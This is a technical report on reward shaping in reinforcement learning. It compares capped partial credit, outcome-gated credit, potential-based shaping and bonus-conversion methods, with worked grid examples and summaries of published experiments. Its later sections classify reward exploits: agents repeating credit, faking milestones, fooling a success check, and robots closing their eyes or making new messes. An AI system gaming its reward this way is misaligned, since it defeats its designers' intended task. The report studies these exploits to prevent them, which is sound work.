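Ordinary partial credit has a similar guarantee if the agent can't succeed without passing every milestone. Suppose the window is bricked up, so that every route to the goal needs the key and the door. Every success now returns R + B. The best policy therefore returns at least p*(R + B), while a policy with success probability p̂ returns at most p̂R + B. Comparing the two gives

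p* − p̂ ≤ (B/R)(1 − p*).

If the agent can be certain of succeeding, the best policy again always succeeds. Otherwise, the agent may prefer a route on which it fails late, after collecting the intermediate rewards, even if that route succeeds less often. Suppose one route to the key crosses a ledge from which the agent falls 20% of the time, but the agent always succeeds if it gets across. Another route always gets the agent through the door but then fails 25% of the time. The ledge route has an expected return of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the other has 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The agent therefore takes the second route, which lowers its chance of success by five percentage points. The most it could lose in this case is ten points.

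The table gives the minimum success rate of the optimal policy under each arrangement, with R = 1 and no discounting. "None" means the optimal policy might never succeed.

| Cap B | Best achievable rate p* | Any capped credit | Outcome-gated credit | All milestones on every successful route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 30% | none | none | none |
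| 0.1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 20% | 22% | 23% |

Changing how the agent earns intermediate rewards helps most when the best policy succeeds reliably. On a hard task, only lowering the cap makes much difference.

### Food and survival in Pacman

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, tested both one-time and repeatable rewards in a small Pacman game. Pacman wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches it. Winning earned 10 and losing earned −10. The researchers varied the rewards for eating each pellet and surviving each step, trained agents with Q-learning, and measured how often the agents won over 1,000 games.

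| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

At 10 per pellet, two pellets earn twice the reward for winning, so this design breaks any cap below R. It did no visible harm and gave the fastest early learning. Pacman can eat each pellet only once and must eat them all to win, so the food rewards are milestones on every successful route. The loss limit for that case, (B/R)(1 − p*), is small even for a large B if the best policy nearly always wins. Some agents won 98.4% of games, so even if the food were worth five times the reward for winning, the limit would be about eight percentage points, ignoring discounting.

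The survival reward has no such protection, because Pacman can earn it on every step without eating. Zhai and colleagues report that the agent focused on dodging the ghost and was eventually caught. The agent's win rate was still rising at 2,500 episodes, so part of the gap may come from slower learning rather than a worse optimal policy.

Zhai and colleagues also give a small example in which the agent never leaves an intermediate state. Success is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, but the agent gets 100 every time it enters a certain square, and it can re-enter the square by walking into a wall. The paper's figure gives the value of staying there as 100, whereas under the paper's update rule the repeated rewards add up to 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. The agent stays in either case. They advise making repeatable rewards "relatively small" compared with the success reward. The per-step limit, (1 − γ)R, quantifies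 this advice and equals 1 here.

They see the same division in the rewards for a program that played the team video game Dota 2. Repeatable gains such as gold and experience earned at most 0.006 per unit, while destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 and winning earned 5. Three towers guard each road to the enemy base, and a team must destroy them in sequence. Together they earn 2.25 + 3 + 4.5 = 9.75, nearly twice the reward for winning. So a design can exceed the cap and still be reasonable when its largest rewards are for things a team must do to win.

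### Faster learning and longer routes

Zhai and colleagues also worked out how much milestones can speed up computing a good policy. Their theory covers deterministic tasks in which the agent can pass each milestone only once and every milestone has the same reward. This report uses R for the success reward and m for the milestone reward, which are B and B_I in the paper, because B already stands for the cap here.

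The calculation, called value iteration, gives every state a value of zero and then repeatedly sweeps through all the states. Each sweep sets a state's value to the highest sum, over the available actions, of the next reward and γ times the next state's current value. A reward at the goal therefore affects states one step away after one sweep, two steps away after two sweeps, and so on. If the start is eight steps from the goal, an agent that always moves towards the highest value needs eight sweeps before it can find its way to the goal.

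Milestones reduce the number of sweeps needed in the paper's single-path setting, where every route passes all of them in the same order. The agent then needs only enough sweeps to cover the longest gap between consecutive milestones, counting the start and the goal as milestones. In the paper's four-by-four grid, two milestones reduce the number from eight to three. The agent still takes the shortest path, since a detour only delays the same rewards.

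Value iteration requires a complete model of the task, so these counts don't predict how many episodes a learning agent needs. The experiments suggest that learning agents benefit too. In a small single-path maze, with rewards of 10 for success and 1 for each milestone, all 100 agents trained by Q-learning reached the goal after 36 episodes, compared with 10 of 100 without the milestone rewards. In a grid with three routes behind locked doors, 90 of 100 agents succeeded after 40 episodes when they were rewarded for keys and doors, compared with 3 of 100 when they weren't. Three neural-network methods showed the same pattern.

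In the multi-path setting, different routes pass different milestones, so the agent may take a longer route to collect more of them. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a grid with four doors, where the shortest route takes 12 steps and passes the fewest doors. Agents earned a reward of 2 for each key or door. One group trained with a success reward of 10 and another with 1,000.

| Training episodes | Successes, R = 10 | Average steps | Successes, R = 1,000 | Average steps |
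|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64/100 | 95.5 | 71/100 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99/100 | 24.7 | 100/100 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100/100 | 22.9 | 100/100 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100/100 | 23.4 | 100/100 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100/100 | 24.0 | 100/100 | 12.2 |

With a success reward of 10, the agents settled on a 24-step route that earned 12 in intermediate rewards. At γ = 0.9, success is worth 3.1 after 12 steps and 0.9 after 24, so the extra milestones only have to make up about 2.3. With a success reward of 1,000, the difference is about 225, which is more than the agents could earn from any set of keys and doors.

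The first design breaks the cap, since 12 is more than 10, but the agents still always reached the goal. Every route here leads to success, so the excess credit only made them take longer. The larger success reward didn't slow early learning, although the agents needed well over a thousand episodes to find the short route.

### Why the theorem also limits the success reward

The multi-path theorem still limits how far R may exceed m, because it describes an agent that always heads for the nearest milestone, then the next nearest, until it can reach the goal directly. A very large success reward can make the agent skip the nearest milestone for one that is farther away but closer to the goal. An agent that goes to the nearest milestone first needs few sweeps, because each state only has to receive the value of a nearby milestone.

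Suppose the nearest milestone is d steps away, another is d + 1 steps away, and the goal is h steps beyond the second. Heading for the nearest is worth at least γ^(d−1)m. Heading for the other is worth γ^d m + γ^(d+h)R. The first is larger whenever

R/m < (1 − γ)/γ^(h+1).

In the theorem, h is the minimum distance between any two milestones or between a milestone and the goal. The milestones must also be far enough apart that a long chain of them elsewhere can't be worth more than the nearest one, which requires γ + γ^h ≤ 1.

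The published theorem has an error here. For γ + γ^h above 1, it requires R/m to lie between 1/(1 − γ^h) and (1 − γ)/γ^(h+1). Multiplying out shows that the lower end is below the upper end only if γ + γ^h is less than 1, so no ratio qualifies. With γ = 0.9 and h = 3, for example, R/m would have to be above 3.7 and below 0.15. The proof includes the claim that the interval is valid, but its algebra supports the range only when γ + γ^h is below 1. In that case the theorem already allows any ratio up to 1/(1 − γ^h), so the two ranges join and any ratio below (1 − γ)/γ^(h+1) works.

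With that correction, the theorem covers few practical designs. Milestones must be at least 22 steps apart at γ = 0.9, and at least 459 at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 and a spacing of 30 steps, R can be at most 2.6 times the reward for one milestone. The theorem does not cover the four-door grid, because its shortest route is only 12 steps. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that agents succeed under broader ones.

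A second theorem covers states from which the agent can reach the goal without passing another milestone. It guarantees that the agent goes straight to the goal if it isn't much farther away than the nearest milestone. With γ = 0.9, milestones five steps apart and R = 5m, the goal can be up to two steps farther away. Raising R to 500m extends this to only three steps, partly because the agent can still collect the success reward after a detour.

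Neither theorem is a reason to keep the success reward low. The limit on R/m preserves a guarantee about the number of sweeps, not the quality of the final policy. In the four-door grid, agents with R = 500m learned to succeed about as quickly as those with R = 5m, and their final route was half as long.

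## Building a potential-based reward

The key and door rewards biased the agent towards the door route because it kept them even when it failed. Potential-based shaping rewards the same milestones but deducts the total when the episode ends. A designer builds it in three steps:

1. Choose a potential Φ for every state, higher where the agent seems closer to success.
2. At every step, add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward.
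3. Set Φ to zero in the state that ends the episode, after success and failure alike.

In the grid, let Φ be 0 without the key, 0.2 with the key and 0.5 once the door is open. The table follows an agent that picks up the key on move 3, opens the door on move 7 and finishes on move 12.

| Move | Event | Added reward, γ = 1 | Added reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Walks to the key | 0 | 0 |
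| 3 | Picks up the key | +0.2 | +0.198 |
| 4–6 | Carries the key | 0 | −0.002 each |
| 7 | Opens the door | +0.3 | +0.295 |
| 8–11 | Walks on | 0 | −0.005 each |
| 12 | Episode ends | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent gets a reward on move 3, as early as it would with ordinary milestones, and loses 0.5 on move 12 whether or not it reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks the final deduction because it comes late, but small deductions between milestones make up the difference. Discounted to the start, the added rewards total exactly zero in both columns.

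With γ = 1, the three ways of giving partial credit compare as follows:

| Method | Door route, success | Door route, failure | Door route, average | Window route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped milestones | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Outcome-gated credit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

With shaping, the door route is worth 0.6, the same as without it, so the window is the better choice. The potential is still poor because it draws an untrained agent towards the door and may delay it in finding the window. A better potential would also rise as the agent approached the window.

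### Why the optimal policy stays the same

Take any episode of N steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the two ends of the episode cancels in the same way, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

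With Φ(s_N) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains of the summed shaping reward. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. If training stops at a policy within ε of the best shaped return, that policy is also within ε of the best original return, which a capped reward doesn't guarantee.

The argument also holds from any state in the middle of an episode. The value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action in that state stays the best. This is true regardless of how random the task is or how well Φ is chosen.

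Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer adds a fixed reward that can't be written as γΦ(next) − Φ(current), the addition changes the optimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and original reward. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the task therefore needs the potential-based form, but other rewards can be harmless in a particular task. For example, if the added rewards are for milestones that lie on every successful route, a policy that always succeeds remains optimal.

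Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based rewards are still the only safe additions when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as jumping diagonally across a grid, but knows nothing else about the transitions. This holds if, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions could produce them. The proof assumes γ below 1, bounded rewards and endless episodes, with a finished episode treated as one that stays in its last state forever.

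### If the final potential isn't zero

Skipping the third step turns the shaping reward into ordinary partial credit. Suppose the door still counts as open when the episode ends, so the last state has a potential of 0.5. With γ = 1, the door route then returns 1.5 on success and 0.5 on failure, the same as with capped milestones.

If Φ is zero at the start and never negative, the leftover term Φ(s_N) is partial credit for the agent's final state. It can't exceed the largest value of Φ, which is the cap B, so the earlier bounds on lost success apply. (If final potentials can be negative, B is the gap between the highest and the lowest.) One-time milestone rewards are therefore potential-based shaping without the final deduction, as long as the state records which milestones the agent has passed.

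*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the potentials of terminal states make an agent prefer the wrong ending. The agent can end an episode in one of two states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In the terms used for caps, R is 100 and the potentials at the two endings differ by 990.

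In earlier work, Grześ had proposed setting the added reward to zero on the last step instead. This fails because the agent keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. In the door example, the agent would never receive the deduction of 0.5 on move 12. Code that adds the shaping reward only while an episode is still running has the same flaw.

Grześ also shows that with γ = 1, every ending can share the same nonzero potential, because it adds the same amount to the return whichever ending the agent reaches. But with γ below 1, a shared final potential C adds γ^N C, so a positive C rewards the agent for ending early, even in failure, and a negative C rewards delay.

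Agents learning together can also settle on a bad outcome. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10. If the worst outcome has a large potential that remains when the game ends, that outcome becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

#### Endings and time limits

Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a training episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the time limit is part of the task, for example if an agent fails by not finishing by step 200. In that case, the state should include the time remaining.

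Often, though, the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, and the task would have continued. Many learning algorithms then add an estimate of the last state's value. Under shaping, that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), so the designer should leave the potential unchanged. Suppose training cuts an episode off just after the door opens, with γ = 1. The state is worth 0.6 under the original reward and 0.1 under shaping. The agent has already received 0.5 in added rewards, and 0.5 + 0.1 gives the correct value of 0.6. Setting the potential to zero would subtract 0.5 a second time and make the door route look worth only 0.1. So the potential should be zero exactly where the learning algorithm assigns the future zero value.

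### Rewards for standing still

Potential-based shaping can reward an agent for standing still without changing the optimal policy. If γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with Φ = −10 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. With R = 1, that is ten times the limit of 0.01 for ordinary repeatable rewards.

An agent one step from the goal, where the potential is −10, earns a shaping reward of 0.1 for each step it waits, so waiting forever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Reaching the goal on the next step returns 11, with 1 for success and 10 because the potential rises from −10 to zero. Without shaping, the two returns would be 0 and 1, so shaping adds 10 to each.

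With a negative potential, an agent that has never reached the end of an episode has seen only the per-step shaping rewards, which are positive when it stands still. It may well learn to stand still first and discover much later that finishing is worth more. A positive potential instead penalizes standing still, by 0.1 per step at Φ = 10, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has a reason to move on or end the episode.

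### Shaping as a choice of starting values

A learning algorithm such as Q-learning starts with an estimate of each action's value. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding Φ to those starting estimates and training on the original reward.

Suppose two Q-learning agents have identical experience, but only one receives shaping rewards. The other starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Q-learning moves an estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The shaping reward adds γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the shaped agent's target, but its estimates for the next state are lower by Φ(next), which reduces the target by γΦ(next). The γΦ(next) terms cancel, so its target is lower by Φ(current) and the gap between the agents never changes. Since the gap is the same for every action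 in a state, both agents rank the actions identically.

This explains why Zhou and colleagues' agent explored poorly when it used tier rewards as a potential. Where the potential was −1,111, the agent behaved like an unshaped agent whose value estimates started at −1,111, far below any return it could get.

The equivalence holds only if the potential stays fixed during training. It also means that a designer who can set the starting estimates directly does not need shaping. Setting them is easy in a table but hard in a neural network, so shaping is most useful with neural networks.

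Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a perfect potential needs suitable initial estimates of action values. Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested using the highest achievable expected return from each state as Φ. The total reward is then zero on average for the best action and negative for any other. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents with this potential didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps if their estimates started at −1 or 1. Agents that started at zero learned quickly, but their performance took a long time to settle because untried actions had the same estimated value as the best one. Slightly pessimistic initial estimates, 0.01 away from zero, solved this.

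### Choosing the scale of the potential

Müller and Kudenko derive limits on Φ from the first time an agent updates each estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only original reward is R at the goal. If the agent moves from state s to the goal, it receives R − Φ(s), which should be positive so that the agent repeats the move. If it moves from s into failure, it receives −Φ(s), which should be negative. Together these give

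0 < Φ(s) < R.

The potential, like a cap, should stay below the success reward, though here the reason is the speed of learning. If the open door had a potential of 1.5, the last step of the agent's first success would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The optimal policy would not change, but the agent would initially learn to avoid the move that succeeded.

When the original reward also includes a reward r on every ordinary step, the range becomes r < Φ(s) < R. If success earns the same −1 as every other step, no potential fits. Shaping can't then distinguish a good ending from a bad one, because it sets both potentials to zero. (For estimates that start at Q₀, the paper subtracts (1 − γ)Q₀ from both limits. Since nothing follows a final step, subtracting Q₀ itself would be more accurate.)

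Discounting creates another difficulty. With a positive potential, an improvement of δ earns a positive reward only if

δ > (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ.

At γ = 0.95 and Φ = 0.5, an increase in Φ of less than 0.026 therefore brings a penalty. A smooth potential that rises by a tiny amount per step can discourage progress, especially near the goal, where Φ is largest. With negative potentials, the agent can instead earn a reward for slipping back slightly. To fix this, Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially. Every useful step then earns a positive reward if it multiplies Φ by more than 1/γ.

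#### Shifting every potential by a constant

The designer can also add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the endings. This adds exactly b to the reward on every step but the last. Müller and Kudenko recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

which cancels both the ordinary step reward and the effect of the starting estimates. The preferences among states stay the same, so the agent only has to learn from the differences in potential.

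They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and episodes of at most 250 steps, using the distance to the goal as the potential. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they tried three starting estimates and three shifts. For each starting estimate, only the recommended shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

With a reward of −1 per step, the recommended shift was again the only good one, but some of the five runs converged quickly and others not at all. This is because of the shift's size. If the estimates start at zero, b is 1 and the potentials move down by 1/0.05 = 20. Every episode then earns about 20 on its last step, even if it ends at a time limit, because the potential was set to zero there too. Some agents learned to go back and forth around the square where an earlier episode had run out of time. This is the same hazard as standing still at Φ = −10, since shifting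 all potentials to strongly negative values makes every ending attractive to an inexperienced agent.

They also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, potentials with b at or below zero sped up learning, while a positive b left performance near zero. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until it drives out of a valley, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably. The best policies came from b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. The effect of the shift's sign therefore seems to carry over to neural networks, but the precise value mattered less in Cart Pole than in the grid.

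### Converting other bonuses

A designer may already have a helpful bonus and not want to invent a potential. Common examples are exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. They often depend on the agent's whole history, so no potential over single states can reproduce them.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to convert such bonuses. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a general method whose potential depends on the action and the time as well as the state. The shift in value then also depends on the action, so the agent has to correct for it when choosing. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method preserves the best first action of an episode but can make later actions worse.

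Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) is a simpler alternative. It multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. The agent finishes training on the original reward alone, so by then the bonus can't affect which policy is optimal. But the agent loses the bonus's help, and it needs enough remaining training time to unlearn any bad behavior it learned from the bonus.

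#### Paying the bonus back

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), a method by Forbes and colleagues, gives the agent its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total. As in *ELLA*, the amount subtracted is larger than the total bonus to offset discounting. Unlike *ELLA*, PBIM subtracts it after failures as well as successes, so a failed episode keeps no net bonus either.

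The deduction works because it cancels only past bonuses, which the agent's current action can't change. The method therefore requires that every episode ends and that no bonus depends on later actions. A second version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before adding them up. Without this step, bonuses that are always positive lead to a large final deduction, and the agent initially learns that the late part of an episode is bad.

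Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as the deductions eventually cancel it exactly and never come before it. With a delay of D steps, GRM subtracts each bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a very long delay gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a GRM reward, and that every GRM reward is a potential-based reward that preserves them.

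They tested these methods on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a state shrank with each visit to it during the episode. The table shows results for γ = 0.995, the setting in which the raw bonus distorted behaviour most. "Centred" means the average bonus was subtracted.

| Reward | Training steps to converge | Final episode length |
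|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | Didn't converge | 635 |
| Raw bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Didn't converge | 635 |
| PBIM, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 1, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the raw bonus, the agent delayed finishing so it could collect more of it. All the converted bonuses have the same optimal policies, yet the agents trained on them ranged from quick success to complete failure. Centred PBIM settled on routes about 14 steps longer than the best ones. Its theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent hadn't reached the optimum. The results appear to come from one training run per method, with 16 parallel workers, so small differences are weak evidence. With γ = 0.99, every method ended near 36 or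 37 steps, and the raw bonus converged slightly sooner than centred PBIM.

Forbes and colleagues also tested a simpler task, walking along a cliff, in which the agent didn't need a bonus. They added one from random network distillation (RND), which uses a neural network to reward unfamiliar states. Without a bonus, the agent found the 13-step optimal route in about 500 episodes. With raw RND, it needed about 4,000 to get similar rewards. With the centred conversions, it learned almost as quickly as it did without a bonus.

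#### A much harder game

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then tested the same methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. None of the methods beat raw RND.

The agent trained with PBIM never scored a point. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and the bonus had a discount factor of 0.99, so subtracting an early bonus at the end of an episode could mean multiplying it by about 10^19. Penalties of that size drove the agent to stand still on every step. GRM with a delay of one step avoided such large penalties but still scored significantly less than raw RND. PIES did well at first, but its performance declined rapidly as its coefficient approached zero halfway through training and never recovered, evidently because the agent still needed the bonus.

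The researchers' own method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), lets the agent keep a bonus as long as it doesn't change which actions are best. The learning algorithm estimates future original reward and future bonus separately. If an action looks worse than the current policy on original reward, ADOPS reduces its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

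In the grid, we can treat each route as a single action, with γ = 1 and a bonus of 0.5 for the door. The window gives a total of 1, and the door gives 0.6 in original reward. If the agent currently takes the window, ADOPS cuts the door's bonus to just under 0.4, which keeps the door's total just below 1. If the agent currently takes the door, its total is 1.1, and ADOPS raises the window's total from 1 to 1.1, which only produces a tie. The proof therefore has to assume that training won't settle on the door, on the grounds that the window is never worse and is strictly better once the agent has switched. It also needs accurate estimates, which an untrained agent doesn't have.

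For this reason, the researchers also tested ADOPES, a version that phases in the corrections during training. Every version of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM, but only ADOPES was significantly better than raw RND, the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The evidence for that advantage comes from one game, and the margin was modest.

ADOPS also permits rewards that no potential can express. For example, a bonus equal to the original reward doubles it, which never changes the optimal policy, and ADOPS in its ideal form would leave that bonus unchanged. This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved, because their result applies to a fixed addition that must preserve the optimal policy for every original reward, whereas this bonus changes with the original reward.

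### Potentials that last through training

PBIM resets everything at the end of an episode. *BAMDP Shaping* argues that this is inappropriate for rewarding information, because what an agent has learned about the task keeps its value after the episode ends. The paper lets Φ depend on the entire training history and carries Φ over between episodes.

The final potential of an episode is then not zero, so it acts as partial credit. Requiring Φ to be bounded and never to decrease during training limits the harm. If Φ counts how many of 100 levers the agent has tried, for example, it can rise by one at most 100 times, however long training lasts. More generally, for any small ε, Φ eventually has less than ε left to rise. From then on, shaping can favour one policy over another only by less than ε, so the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the true optimum. In effect, these requirements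 cap the total credit over the whole of training, whereas an ordinary cap allows the same credit again in every episode.

In an experiment with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, this potential led agents to try more levers early on, and they still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour instead kept agents switching between the right lever and others.

The Mountain Car task is a more realistic comparison. The car must first drive up the slope opposite the goal to build up speed, so distance from the bottom of the valley is a natural measure of progress. Agents that received this distance as a direct reward learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. A third group used the greatest distance reached so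 far in training, smoothed over time, as the potential. Over ten runs, these agents learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it.

The bound on Φ matters because a potential that counted everything the agent had seen would keep rising in front of a screen that showed endless new pictures. The agent could then earn credit by watching the screen in every episode, however long training went on.

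An unbounded potential can make ordinary shaping change the optimal policy when episodes have no time limit. As Jenner and colleagues note, the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) vanishes over an endless episode only if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. For example, an endless staircase might have an exit on every stair, with R = 1 for leaving and a potential of 2/γ^n on stair n. Climbing from stair n to the next adds γ × 2/γ^(n+1) − 2/γ^n = 0, so an agent that climbs forever gets a return of 0. An agent that leaves from stair n gets γ^n − 2, which is at most −1. The optimal policy is therefore to climb forever, although Φ is zero at every ending. A time limit that counted as failure would make leaving immediately optimal again, because the last step would subtract the potential of the stair the agent had reached.

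## Testing which exploits remain

No safeguard removes every reward exploit, so a designer needs to know which ones are left. They fall into four kinds:

1. The agent collects the same credit repeatedly, as the circling bicycle did.
2. The agent collects credit for real progress, then stops short of success or puts it off.
3. The agent fakes a milestone by triggering the check for it without making the progress.
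4. The agent fools the success check and receives R for a task it hasn't completed.

The table shows how each safeguard affects these exploits, assuming that outcome-gated credit is capped below R and that the potential is zero at the end of every episode.

| Exploit | Per-step limit | Episode cap | Outcome-gated credit | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating credit | Makes finishing worth more than another lap | Limits the gain to B | Removes the gain if success is certain, otherwise limits it | Removes the gain |
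| Stopping or delaying | Prevents delay only | Limits the gain to B | Same as above | Removes the gain |
| Faking a milestone | No effect on a single fake | Limits the gain to B | Same as above | Removes the gain |
| Fooling the success check | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Suppose the agent can drop the key and pick it up again in two moves, earning 0.2 each time. For a reward that the agent can collect every k steps, the per-step limit becomes (1 − γ^k)R, or about 0.02 here with γ = 0.99 and R = 1. The key reward is ten times this limit, so the agent does better by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key than by finishing. With a cap of 0.5, the agent stops doing this after the third pickup but keeps the reward it has collected. Under potential-based shaping, dropping the key and picking it up again adds nothing, as in the bicycle example.

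If an agent takes the door route for its one-time credit and then fails, only potential-based shaping cancels all of that credit. The per-step limit has no effect because nothing on that route repeats.

Suppose the agent can fake a milestone because the door's sensor reads "open" whenever the agent rattles the handle. With ordinary milestone rewards, the agent gets 0.3 for rattling. Under shaping, it gets 0.3 when the reading changes to "open" and loses it when the reading changes back or the episode ends. The gain and loss cancel however unreliable the sensor is, as long as the code uses the same reading for a state when the agent enters and leaves it. But rattling is still an easy way to get an early reward, so an untrained agent may spend a long time on it.

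### Exploits in the success reward

None of the four safeguards helps with the faulty goal sensor, which also fires when the agent bumps the wall behind the goal. Suppose the bump takes eight moves and the window route takes ten. With γ = 0.99, the bump returns 0.932 and the window route returns 0.914. Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every policy equally, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so the bump's return stays about 0.019 higher.

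Ordinary partial credit can sometimes remove such a lead. A one-time reward of 0.05 for climbing onto the windowsill on move 9 raises the window route to 0.960, which is more than the bump returns. No potential can do this, because a reward that never changes the optimal policy can't correct a bad one either. (Repairing the sensor would be better, but the designer has to know about the fault for either remedy.)

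Potential-based shaping adds no new optimal policy, but it preserves every exploit already in the original reward. A cap limits how much reward an agent can get by exploiting the intermediate rewards, but the agent still benefits from the exploit whenever its alternatives return less.

Jenner and colleagues give a condition that serves as a quick test for new exploits. For given transitions, an added reward preserves the optimal policies under every possible original reward exactly when all policies are optimal under the added reward alone. A designer can set the success reward to zero and check whether some behaviours still earn more than others. With the key and door milestones, the door route earns 0.5 and the window route earns nothing, so the milestones change the optimal policy for at least one original reward. Potential-based shaping passes the test because every behaviour earns the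 same from it.

### Capping the whole reward

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss capping the maximum possible reward, not just partial credit. This is one of ten preliminary ideas they list against reward hacking, their name for reward exploits. They think it may be effective in some cases because it can prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies". Suppose a software bug gives a reward of 1,000,000, but the agent triggers it in only one of every 1,000 attempts. Each attempt earns 1,000 on average, while an honest success earns 1. If the designer caps the total reward at 1, each attempt to trigger the bug earns 0.001 on average.

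"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a cap can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, closing its eyes earns as much as cleaning the office, so a cap low enough to reduce the reward for the exploit would reduce the reward for honest cleaning equally. The paper adds that the designer might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step. It discusses capping in only a few sentences and includes no experiment, but the grid calculations support both points.

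A cap works better in another of their examples. A robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans may make new messes to clean. If its total reward is capped, it gains nothing by making more messes once it reaches the cap.

### Can a reward be impossible to exploit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an improvement under the training reward can never make the agent worse under the true one.

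Unhackability is a very strict standard. In the grid, reducing the milestone rewards to a total of 0.3 makes the window the better route again, but the capped reward is still hackable. An agent that reaches the goal through the window in 15% of episodes and otherwise does nothing returns 0.15 under both the original and capped rewards. An agent that always opens the door and then stops returns 0 under the original reward but 0.3 under the capped one, so the cap doesn't prevent the ranking from reversing. The same reversal is possible with any cap above zero, since an agent's success rate can be above zero but below B/R. Training could also plausibly go wrong this way, because reliable milestone rewards can draw an agent away from a route on which it only occasionally succeeds.

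Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. In any finite environment, if two rewards are unhackable across all stationary policies (those that choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone), either they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when policies that are far from optimal, or that act very randomly, are excluded.

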